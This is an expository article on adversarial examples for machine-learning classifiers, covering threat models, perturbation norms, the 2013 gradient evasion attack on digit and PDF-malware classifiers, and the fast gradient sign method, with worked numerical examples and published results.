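# Adversarial examples and how gradient methods such as projected gradient descent generate them

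## What an adversarial example is and how the task is stated

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the most familiar cases, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts a viewer would barely notice, and an image classifier that had recognised the subject now labels it as something else. *Lecture 11* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), the notes for an MIT course on deep learning, shows a picture of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after such a change.

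The idea is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. In 2013 Biggio and others used gradients to fool classifiers of digits and malware. The idea gained wide attention from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues had shown that deep networks for object recognition can be fooled by imperceptible changes to an image.

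*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a legitimate one. Most work on gradient methods uses a narrower definition, in which an adversarial example is an input x' = x + δ, where x is a real input and δ is a perturbation that must be small in some stated sense.

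### One classifier, two uses of its gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

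Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture of a pig the logits 3 for "pig", 1 for "airliner" and 0 for "cat". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The loss measures how much the output disagrees with the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability, so the loss here is about 0.17. An attacker then alters the picture so that the logits become 1.5, 2.5 and 0. The probability of "pig" drops to 0.25, the loss rises to 1.37 and the predicted label changes to "airliner". The margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, falls from 2 to −1.

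Finding such an alteration is close to training run in reverse. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on labelled data. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues write the two problems in parallel, with y for the correct label:

Training: minimise L(θ, x, y) over θ

Attack: maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in Δ

Training and gradient-based attacks both rely on backpropagation, the algorithm that works backwards through a network's layers to find how its output responds to small changes. In training, these are changes to the weights. Applied to the pixels instead, the algorithm gives the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. The direction matters a great deal, since random noise of similar size rarely produces a wrong label.

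The set Δ contains the perturbations the attacker may use. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the image of the pig with a photograph of an airliner, and the classifier's new label would be correct.

### The smallest perturbation and the most damaging one

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the two standard ways to define "small but harmful" exactly. The review treats images as the standard case, because people can judge at a glance whether two pictures look alike and because image classifiers have a simpler structure than models for graphs or audio. It sorts defences into three groups: hiding the model's gradients, retraining the model to withstand attack, and detecting adversarial inputs before they reach it.

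One formulation asks for the minimal perturbation, the least change that makes the classifier F wrong:

δ_min = the δ with the smallest ‖δ‖ such that F(x + δ) ≠ y

Xu and colleagues call the size of δ_min, r(x, F) = ‖δ_min‖, the robustness of F at x. Averaging r over the data gives a single figure for the model, and a larger figure means that attackers must make bigger changes.

The other formulation fixes a perturbation budget ε in advance and asks for the "most-adversarial example", the worst input within reach:

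x_adv = the x' with the largest loss L(θ, x', y) such that ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

Many of the white-box attacks in the review fit one formulation or the other. The attack of Szegedy and colleagues looks for the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) addresses the fixed-budget problem by repeatedly taking small steps that raise the loss and moving the point back whenever it leaves the budget. The fixed-budget problem is more convenient in practice. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a medical-imaging study, gives the usual reason: the exact minimum is hard to find in a non-linear network with many inputs, so researchers often bound the perturbation and look for any error inside the bound.

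Solving the minimal problem exactly for every test input would give the model's robust accuracy at every budget ε. An input has an adversarial example within ε if and only if r(x, F) ≤ ε, so robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs with r(x, F) > ε.

Maximising the loss within a fixed budget can fail to find a misclassified input, because a correctly labelled point can have a higher loss than a mislabelled one. With three classes, for example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the true class first, give a correct label and a cross-entropy loss of 0.92, while probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a wrong label and a loss of only 0.80. An attacker who found the maximum loss could therefore choose a correctly labelled point and miss a mislabelled one nearby. But if the highest loss anywhere within the budget is below ln 2, about 0.69, the true class always has a probability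 above one half, so the budget contains no adversarial example.

Neither problem is easy to solve exactly. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing robustness to norm-bounded perturbations is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A practical attack may find a loss below the true maximum or a perturbation larger than the true minimum. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is.

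### Adversarial risk and ordinary risk

The quantity that ordinary training tries to reduce is the risk, the average loss over the distribution D from which the data come. Replacing each input by the worst one within its budget gives the adversarial risk:

R(F) = average over (x, y) from D of L(θ, x, y)

R_adv(F) = average over (x, y) from D of [ max L(θ, x', y) over ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε ]

If a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three images, and the highest losses within the budget are 0.2, 2.5 and 3.0, its risk is 0.2 and its adversarial risk is 1.9. Adversarial risk is never lower than risk, because the attacker can always leave x unchanged. Since adversarial risk is the mean of the worst-case losses across images, a low value does not rule out a few inputs that are easy to attack.

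Xu and colleagues stress that x' need not follow the distribution D. Good performance on a test set, which estimates ordinary risk, is therefore little evidence of low adversarial risk. Gilmer and colleagues cite their own earlier result on one high-dimensional dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in a hundred million ordinary test points. Mądry and colleagues think such vulnerability is unsurprising because the standard training objective does not account for an adversary.

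Random testing is also unlikely to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas someone searching deliberately might find one quickly.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Everything so far depends on ‖δ‖, the size of the perturbation. The common measures are the Lp norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define by

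‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

The L1 norm of a perturbation is the total absolute change across all features, and the L2 norm is its Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change increasingly determines the Lp norm, and the limit, L∞, is the largest absolute change to any single feature. L0 counts the features that change, and is called a norm in the literature although it is not strictly one.

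Adding the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) to a four-pixel greyscale image x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) gives x' = (0.23, 0.46, 0.70, 0.90). Two pixels differ, and the largest change is 0.04. The absolute changes sum to 0.07, and the Euclidean length of δ is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The table compares this perturbation with one that adds 0.025 to every pixel.

| Measure | δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | δ = (0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) |
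|---|---|---|
| L∞, largest change | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| L2, Euclidean length | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L1, total change | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| L0, pixels changed | 2 | 4 |

Suppose two perturbations have the same L2 norm, but one is spread evenly over every pixel and the other is concentrated in a few. The even one has a smaller L∞ norm and larger L1 and L0 norms. A limit on the L∞ norm therefore lets an attacker change every pixel a little, while a limit on the L0 norm lets the attacker change a few pixels as much as the valid range permits.

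Papers often state L∞ budgets in pixel units. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite 8/255 as the typical limit in this kind of research. Of the two perturbations in the table, only the even one fits within this limit. Much smaller changes can be enough. Carlini and Wagner made a large ImageNet classifier mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale.

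A budget means little unless the norm and image size are also given. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7 and an L1 total of about 96. Some papers rescale the budget to account for image size. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) divides the L1 total by the number of features and caps the result at 4/255, or 0.0157. The first perturbation in the table, at 0.07/4 = 0.0175, would slightly exceed that cap.

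### What a norm captures of what people see

Researchers adopted norms as a rough approximation of visual similarity. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer, but for most images it is a large perturbation in any Lp norm. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can also range from nearly identical to obviously degraded.

At the customary budget, the change is small but not always invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured its 8/255 perturbations with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on two images and tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well. The average distance was 0.067, compared with 0.006 for re-encoding the same pictures as near-lossless JPEGs and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A person looking closely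 could see the perturbation in a minority of images.

The amount of noise people tolerate also depends on the kind of image. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on which levels of noise they could not perceive. They chose 16/255 for L∞ (twice the usual budget), 2 for L2 and 20 for L1.

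One response is to set the budget in terms of LPIPS distance, as *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does, on the grounds that nobody can efficiently compute the true perceptual distance. The drawback is that the definition of "small" then depends on another neural network.

Carlini and colleagues defend the simple norms on different grounds. They concede that real attackers do not stay within an Lp ball, the set of points within Lp distance ε of x. But they argue that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too, so robustness inside it is necessary but not sufficient. The precise definition also lets researchers compare methods. Rando and colleagues describe even this limited problem as still largely unsolved.

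### The choices that fix the task

An attacker or evaluator has to specify a threat model before computing anything. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion from poisoning by the stage at which the attack occurs. An evasion attacker alters the inputs a trained model receives in use, for instance by sticking tape on a road sign. A poisoning attacker interferes with training, typically by planting or modifying training data. Adversarial examples in the sense used here are a form of evasion because they don't change the model's weights.

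An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attack seeks one the attacker has chosen. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss computed for the desired label t instead of raising the loss for the true label. The difficulty depends on t, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, to describe attacks on particular samples or users, and use "specific" and "generic" errors for the distinction made here.

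An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the architecture, weights and gradients, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box covers the cases between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, though Xu and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who trains a generator with full access to the model and later attacks without that access. Outsiders seldom have white-box access to a commercial model, but evaluators assume it because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but not vice versa. Security engineers have long made the same assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, that the adversary knows how the defence works.

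The attacker's capabilities determine which changes are feasible. A digital image x' must at least remain valid, with every value between 0 and 1, and an attacker may face further limits, such as the separate cap on each pixel in *Don't Waste the Noise*. For other kinds of input, a norm may be the wrong constraint. Altered malware must still work as malware, however many bytes change. Gilmer and colleagues rank the possibilities by how tightly they restrict the attacker. The strictest allows only changes that nobody can distinguish from the original, followed by changes that preserve its content, inputs that merely look unsuspicious, and no restriction at all. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or add a border because the audience will tolerate it. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could find no compelling real case in which an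 attacker needed strict indistinguishability, the condition closest to the small-norm setting.

*VoteAlign* (2026), which proposes a detector for adversarial images, defines the task as an untargeted attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The attacker has white-box access to the classifier and an L∞ budget of 3/255, on pixel values between 0 and 1. The evaluation counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, which excludes ordinary mistakes. The attacks are designed to fool only the classifier, and the detector is applied afterwards, so the detection rates apply only to an attacker who doesn't try to avoid detection.

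## The 2013 gradient attack on digit and malware classifiers

A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in an email, so anyone who knows the weights can tell, without calculus, which words to change. In the first attacks on learned classifiers, from 2004 to 2006, Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek, and others misspelled words typical of spam or added words typical of legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli explain that the idea was to change the words with the largest absolute weights first. Before 2010, researchers had proposed filters with more even weights, so that a spammer would have to alter more words. In the NIST (2025) taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

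Non-linear classifiers looked safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a non-linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the detector's non-linear transformation of the features was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli recall that this result made them wonder what an attack designed for non-linear classifiers would do. An attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input shows which features to change.

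In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues turned this idea into an attack on any classifier with a differentiable output.

### Minimising the classifier's score

The attack deals with two classes, legitimate (−1) and malicious (+1). The classifier computes a number g(x), called the discriminant function, and labels x legitimate if g(x) is below zero and malicious otherwise. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker tries to solve

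minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

This is the fixed-budget problem in different notation. The altered input is x, the perturbation budget is d_max, and the attacker lowers g instead of raising the loss. Biggio and colleagues let the choice of distance d depend on the application, because it should reflect how much effort the changes take. For spam, d might be the number of altered words.

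Biggio and colleagues have the attacker push g(x) as low as the budget allows, so that the classifier makes a confident error. The label is already wrong once g(x) falls below zero, but the defender could catch a sample just below zero by moving the threshold slightly. If the altered sample scores −0.01, a threshold of −0.05 catches it. To catch a sample that scores −2, the defender would also have to flag every legitimate input that scores between −2 and 0.

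Biggio and Roli later wrote that the main misconception about adversarial examples is that they should be minimally perturbed. They argue that minimal perturbations are useful for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but that a security test should assume an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget. Repeating the test with increasing budgets shows how quickly the classifier's performance falls. Confident errors are also more likely to transfer to another model.

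### The algorithm

The algorithm takes the starting sample x⁰, a step size t, a small tolerance and a weight λ. The weight controls an extra term in the objective F, explained below, which draws the search towards legitimate data. With λ = 0, F is simply g. The algorithm then repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of F at the current point and rescale it to length 1.
2. Take a step of length t in the opposite direction.
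3. If the new point is further than d_max from x⁰, project it onto the boundary of the allowed region.
4. Stop if F has almost ceased to fall.

The paper gives the stopping rule as F(xᵐ) − F(xᵐ⁻¹) < ε, where ε is a tolerance, not the perturbation budget. Taken literally, this rule would end the loop at the first step that decreases F, because the left side would be negative. The sensible reading is to stop when the decrease, F(xᵐ⁻¹) − F(xᵐ), falls below ε.

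An example attack on the linear classifier g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 starts at (1, 1), with a step size of 0.5 and a Euclidean budget of 1.2. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to unit length.

| Point | Distance from x⁰ | g |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| Step 1: (0.7, 0.6) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Step 2: (0.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Step 3 before projection: (0.1, −0.2) | 1.5 | −2.5 |
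| Step 3 after projection: (0.28, 0.04) | 1.2 | −1 |

The second step only reaches the boundary, where the label is still "malicious". The third step goes outside the budget, and projection moves the result back to a point that the classifier labels legitimate. A fourth step would end at the same point after projection, so the algorithm stops.

The allowed region can include other limits, such as keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 or only letting counts rise. PGD is the same combination of gradient steps and projection, and Biggio and Roli point out that researchers working on deep networks later rediscovered it independently.

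### Gradients for three kinds of classifier

A linear classifier computes g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the feature weights and b is a constant. Its gradient is w at every point, so the best direction for an attack is the same everywhere. When spammers can change only a limited number of words, this gradient leads to the old advice to change the words with the largest weights first.

An SVM compares the input with its training samples:

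g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here yᵢ is the label of training sample xᵢ, αᵢ is its learned weight, and the kernel k measures how similar x and xᵢ are. The samples with non-zero weights are the support vectors. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where a larger γ makes similarity fall off more quickly with distance. The gradient is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

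A step against this gradient combines a push away from each malicious support vector with a pull towards each legitimate one. The exponential makes the contribution of distant support vectors very small. With γ = 0.5 and equal weights αᵢ, a support vector at distance 1 contributes about 0.6 to the gradient, and one at distance 5 contributes about 0.00002. Therefore, g is almost flat far from all the support vectors.

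The third classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron k has an output δₖ between 0 and 1, vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to that neuron, and wₖ is the weight from the neuron to the output. Both layers use the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

This is backpropagation written out for a small network. Since g now lies between 0 and 1, the decision threshold must lie in that range too. The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but 0.001 when g is 0.999, so the gradient almost vanishes when g is close to 0 or 1. This factor multiplies every component of the gradient equally, so rescaling the gradient to length 1 cancels it and preserves the direction. But a step of ordinary length may still change g so little that the stopping rule ends the attack.

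### The density term

Flat regions are a problem for the attack even when it can keep moving. Training makes a classifier accurate where there are data but constrains g little elsewhere. Gradient descent can enter a region without data and settle at a local minimum where g is still positive, so the classifier still labels the sample "malicious".

Whether this happens depends on the shape of the boundary. Moving away from malicious samples is enough if the boundary encloses the malicious class. If it encloses the legitimate class, the attacker has to get inside, and a path away from the malicious samples may miss the legitimate region. For an attacker who works from a surrogate model, a point that evades the surrogate in a region where it had no training data may not evade the real classifier, because the surrogate is least reliable there.

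Biggio and colleagues address both problems by rewarding points that lie close to known legitimate samples:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over the n samples available to the attacker that the classifier labels legitimate. It is a kernel density estimate, so it is high where these samples are dense. The bandwidth h sets how far each sample's influence extends. Biggio and colleagues call this term the mimicry component, after network attacks that disguise malicious traffic as normal. Its gradient scales as 1/(nh), so they advise choosing λ so that λ/(nh) is at least comparable to the range of g.

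With λ above zero, the attacker no longer follows the steepest descent of g and may need more changes to reach the same score. Biggio and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the probability of evasion and the number of modifications. The group's follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), adds that the λ term can steer the search away from successful evasions in empty regions, which matters most when the attacker can make only a few changes.

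### Pushing a "3" towards a "7"

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 samples to tell "3" from "7", and then altered a "3" that it had classified correctly. The attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier. The changes to all the pixels could add up to at most 5,000 grey levels (an L1 limit) on the 0 to 255 scale, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white or to change all 784 by an average of 6.4. Each iteration changed the image by a total of 10 levels, so the attack could reach the limit in 500 iterations.

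With λ = 0, g fell quickly and the classifier accepted the image as a "7", although it looked only slightly like one. The attack succeeded by making the image unlike a "3". With λ = 10, g fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. Biggio and colleagues note that the density term was not worth using here, since gradient descent without it already evaded the classifier easily.

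This illustration used a single digit and gives no success rate. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on deep learning, notes that a person could easily distinguish the altered digits. The attack limited only the distance from the original image and the range of valid pixel values, so the changes did not have to be imperceptible.

### Evading a detector of malicious PDFs

The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. The classifier's input for each file was a list of counts, one for each of about 100 keywords that describe the file's structure. Biggio and colleagues capped each count at 100. They allowed the attacker only to increase counts, because removing content can break a file. The L1 distance was therefore the number of added keywords, which they varied from 0 to 50.

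Because counts are whole numbers, the attacker cannot take an arbitrarily small step along the gradient. The attacker instead picks the permitted change that best matches the descent direction and also lowers F.

Biggio and colleagues split the files at random into training and test sets of 500, and averaged the results over five splits. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured the false negative rate, the share of malicious files that it missed. A test set held only about 250 legitimate files, so 0.5% is about one file, and the threshold must have depended heavily on which files were in the split.

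They compared two attackers. One had perfect knowledge of the classifier. The other knew the features and the type of classifier but not the trained model, and had to train a surrogate on 100 samples, a fifth the size of the original training set. This attacker could label the samples by submitting them to the real classifier. The table gives the results for three kinds of target.

| Target | Plain descent (λ = 0) | With the density term (λ = 500) |
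|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Almost always evaded with 5 to 10 added keywords | Evaded less often for the same number of changes |
| RBF SVM | Evaded, but more secure than the linear SVM | Evaded much more often with perfect knowledge; no significant gain through a surrogate |
| Neural network | Apparently robust | Evaded much more often, with perfect knowledge or a surrogate |

The linear SVM was vulnerable because its gradient is constant. The attack raised the count of the keyword that lowered g most until that count reached its cap, then moved to the next most effective keyword. Changing the SVM's regularisation, which controls how strictly it fits the training data, made no difference. The density term only diverted the attack from this efficient sequence of changes.

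Against the neural network, plain gradient descent stopped after a few iterations on most malicious files because g was almost flat far from the boundary. The density term gave the attack a direction to follow in these flat regions. The network had seemed robust largely because plain descent got stuck, an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking.

Without the density term, attacks using the surrogate were only slightly less likely to evade the target than attacks with perfect knowledge. However, the surrogate's 100 samples came from the same collection as the target's training data, which favoured the attacker.

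Biggio and colleagues suggest making classifiers enclose the legitimate class more tightly, so that an attacker has to imitate legitimate samples more closely. A defender could penalise models that label empty regions legitimate, or add attack samples to the training set. They expect both methods to increase false alarms.

### Tests of the method by others

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov later tried the attack on PDFrate, a deployed online detector of malicious PDFs. PDFrate combined the votes of 1,000 decision trees and had no usable gradient, so they trained an RBF SVM as a surrogate and ran gradient descent with the density term against it. They could modify 68 of the system's 202 features. All but 3 of their 100 malicious files had originally scored 100%, and the attack lowered the median score to between 29% and 34%, depending on what they knew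 of the training data.

The less successful of these attacks used a surrogate trained on different files. This surrogate classified only 61% of PDFrate's own training data correctly, yet the attack still lowered the scores substantially. Because the algorithm worked on feature values alone, it sometimes produced impossible ones, such as a negative file size. Many features also depended on one another, so the final file never matched the intended values exactly.

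Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, asked when plain gradient descent fails. They attacked SVMs trained on pairs of digits and counted an attack as successful if it changed the label within 30 steps, since more steps would make the changes obvious. Against linear SVMs it always succeeded. Against RBF SVMs the outcome depended on γ, as in these results for turning a "3" into a "4":

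| γ | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% |

All five classifiers were about equally accurate, so accuracy did not indicate which would resist the attack. Han and Rubinstein attribute the difference in resistance to the gaps between classes. When γ is large, each support vector influences only its immediate surroundings, and the classifier's score becomes flat between opposing classes. A point can get stuck there or even move away from the boundary. With more than two classes, descent can also lower the scores of the two leading classes together without changing their order. The distance between support vectors of opposite classes, relative to the kernel's reach, predicted fairly well which models would resist.

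They conclude that a careful choice of γ can make an SVM more robust to this attack without reducing its accuracy, but their alternative attack casts doubt on how much protection that gives. The alternative reduces the ratio f₁/f₂, where f₁ is the leading class's score and f₂ is the runner-up's, instead of reducing f₁ alone. On SVMs that recognised all ten digits, with γ = 0.5, plain descent succeeded about 24% of the time. The ratio method succeeded every time, with changes of about the same total size as those in plain descent's successful attacks.

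The ratio method worked less well when the runner-up's score was negative, reaching 71.2% on a second set of digits, compared with 38.2% for plain descent. On an RBF network, another type of model, it did slightly worse than plain descent (74.1% against 79.9%). It cannot work with two classes, because the two scores are then opposites and their ratio is always −1.

Han and Rubinstein tested gradient descent without the density term, so their results do not measure the full 2013 attack. The results do confirm the weakness that the term was meant to fix, using far more data. A low success rate for plain descent on an RBF SVM is therefore weak evidence that the model has few adversarial examples.

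### Who came first

Biggio and colleagues presented their paper in September 2013. Szegedy and colleagues' paper on deep networks, which introduced the term "adversarial examples", appeared online late that year. This order of publication does not establish who had the idea first. Goodfellow, a co-author of the deep-network paper, calls the two discoveries concurrent in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He gives a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio as his earliest written record of Szegedy's work. Biggio and Roli also describe the discoveries as parallel, and Vassilev and colleagues write that the two groups arrived at gradient-based attacks independently.

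*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits the 2013 evasion paper with two concepts that are still widely used, high-confidence adversarial examples and the surrogate model. Szegedy and colleagues instead contributed the minimal-perturbation attack on deep image classifiers, which used the L-BFGS optimisation method.

Biggio and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could evade a security system, whereas Szegedy and colleagues, according to Biggio and Roli, were trying to understand which features of an image a deep network relies on. Szegedy and colleagues expected that changing the network's label for an image would require visible changes to the object or its background, but found that almost imperceptible changes were enough.

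## A single gradient step: the fast gradient sign method

The 2013 attack computes a new gradient after every step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single gradient is often enough to fool a deep network. Its fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε in the direction of the small input change that raises the loss most.

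### The best step under each norm

Let g be the input gradient at x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

Here g·δ stands for g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. The attacker cannot change the first term, so they try to make g·δ as large as the budget allows.

Under an L∞ budget, every feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others. Feature i contributes gᵢδᵢ to the estimated change in loss, which is largest when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. The best step is therefore ε·sign(g), and it raises the estimated loss by ε‖g‖₁. The step depends only on the sign of each gᵢ, because moving one feature less would not allow another to move more.

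Under an L2 budget, changing one feature more leaves less of the budget for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore ε·g/‖g‖₂, which makes g·δ equal to ε‖g‖₂.

Under an L1 budget, each unit of change to feature i can increase the linearized loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker puts the whole budget into the feature with the largest |gᵢ|. If that feature reaches the end of its valid range, the rest of the budget goes to the feature with the next largest |gᵢ|, as happened with the keyword counts in the attack on the linear PDF detector.

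For g = (4, −2, 2, 1) and ε = 0.1, the three steps are:

| Norm | Best step | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| L2 | (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | 0.5 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

The L∞ step produces the largest rise because a budget of 0.1 permits more total change in that norm. Within one norm, the wrong step produces a smaller rise for the same budget. If the attacker rescales the gradient until its largest change is 0.1, the step is (0.1, −0.05, 0.05, 0.025) and the rise is 0.625 instead of 0.9.

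### The method in its two forms

FGSM is the L∞ step. Xu and colleagues give both forms:

Untargeted: x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Targeted: x' = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

The signs differ because the untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label y, while the targeted attack lowers the loss for the desired label t. With only two classes, the formulas give the same image because lowering one class's probability raises the other's.

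With more classes they usually differ. For cross-entropy, the untargeted gradient is

g = Σₖ pₖ(∇zₖ − ∇z_y)

where zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability. Each wrong class thus pulls on the image in proportion to its current probability. In the earlier example, where the model gave "airliner" 0.11 and "cat" 0.04, the pull towards "airliner" has nearly three times the weight.

After the step, the attacker clips any pixel that has left the valid range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Other one-step attacks change only the direction. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes Fast Gradient L2, which uses the L2 step. Another version adds the raw gradient, which *Adversarial Examples* says puts no limit on individual pixels and can produce larger local differences.

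### Why small changes can add up

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that deep networks are too linear, whereas researchers had previously suspected that the networks were too non-linear.

The gradient of a linear score w·x + b with respect to x is w, so the step ε·sign(w) raises the score by ε‖w‖₁. If the n weights have an average absolute value of m, the rise is εmn, which grows with the number of features while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score changes by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. In logistic regression, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. Lowering the score by 3.92 reduces the probability to 13%.

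Random noise changes the score far less. If every weight has size 0.05 and the attacker adds or subtracts 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.14, 1/28 as much as with the fast gradient sign method.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers make them behave almost linearly because this makes training easier. For example, the ReLU, a common unit, outputs a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. The researchers therefore expected a perturbation that damages a linear model to damage such networks too.

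### The first experiments

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled it a gibbon after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked the whole test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The softmax classifier in the table is a linear model. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

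| Model and data | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the MNIST perturbations were easy to see, although people could still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale because the images were preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

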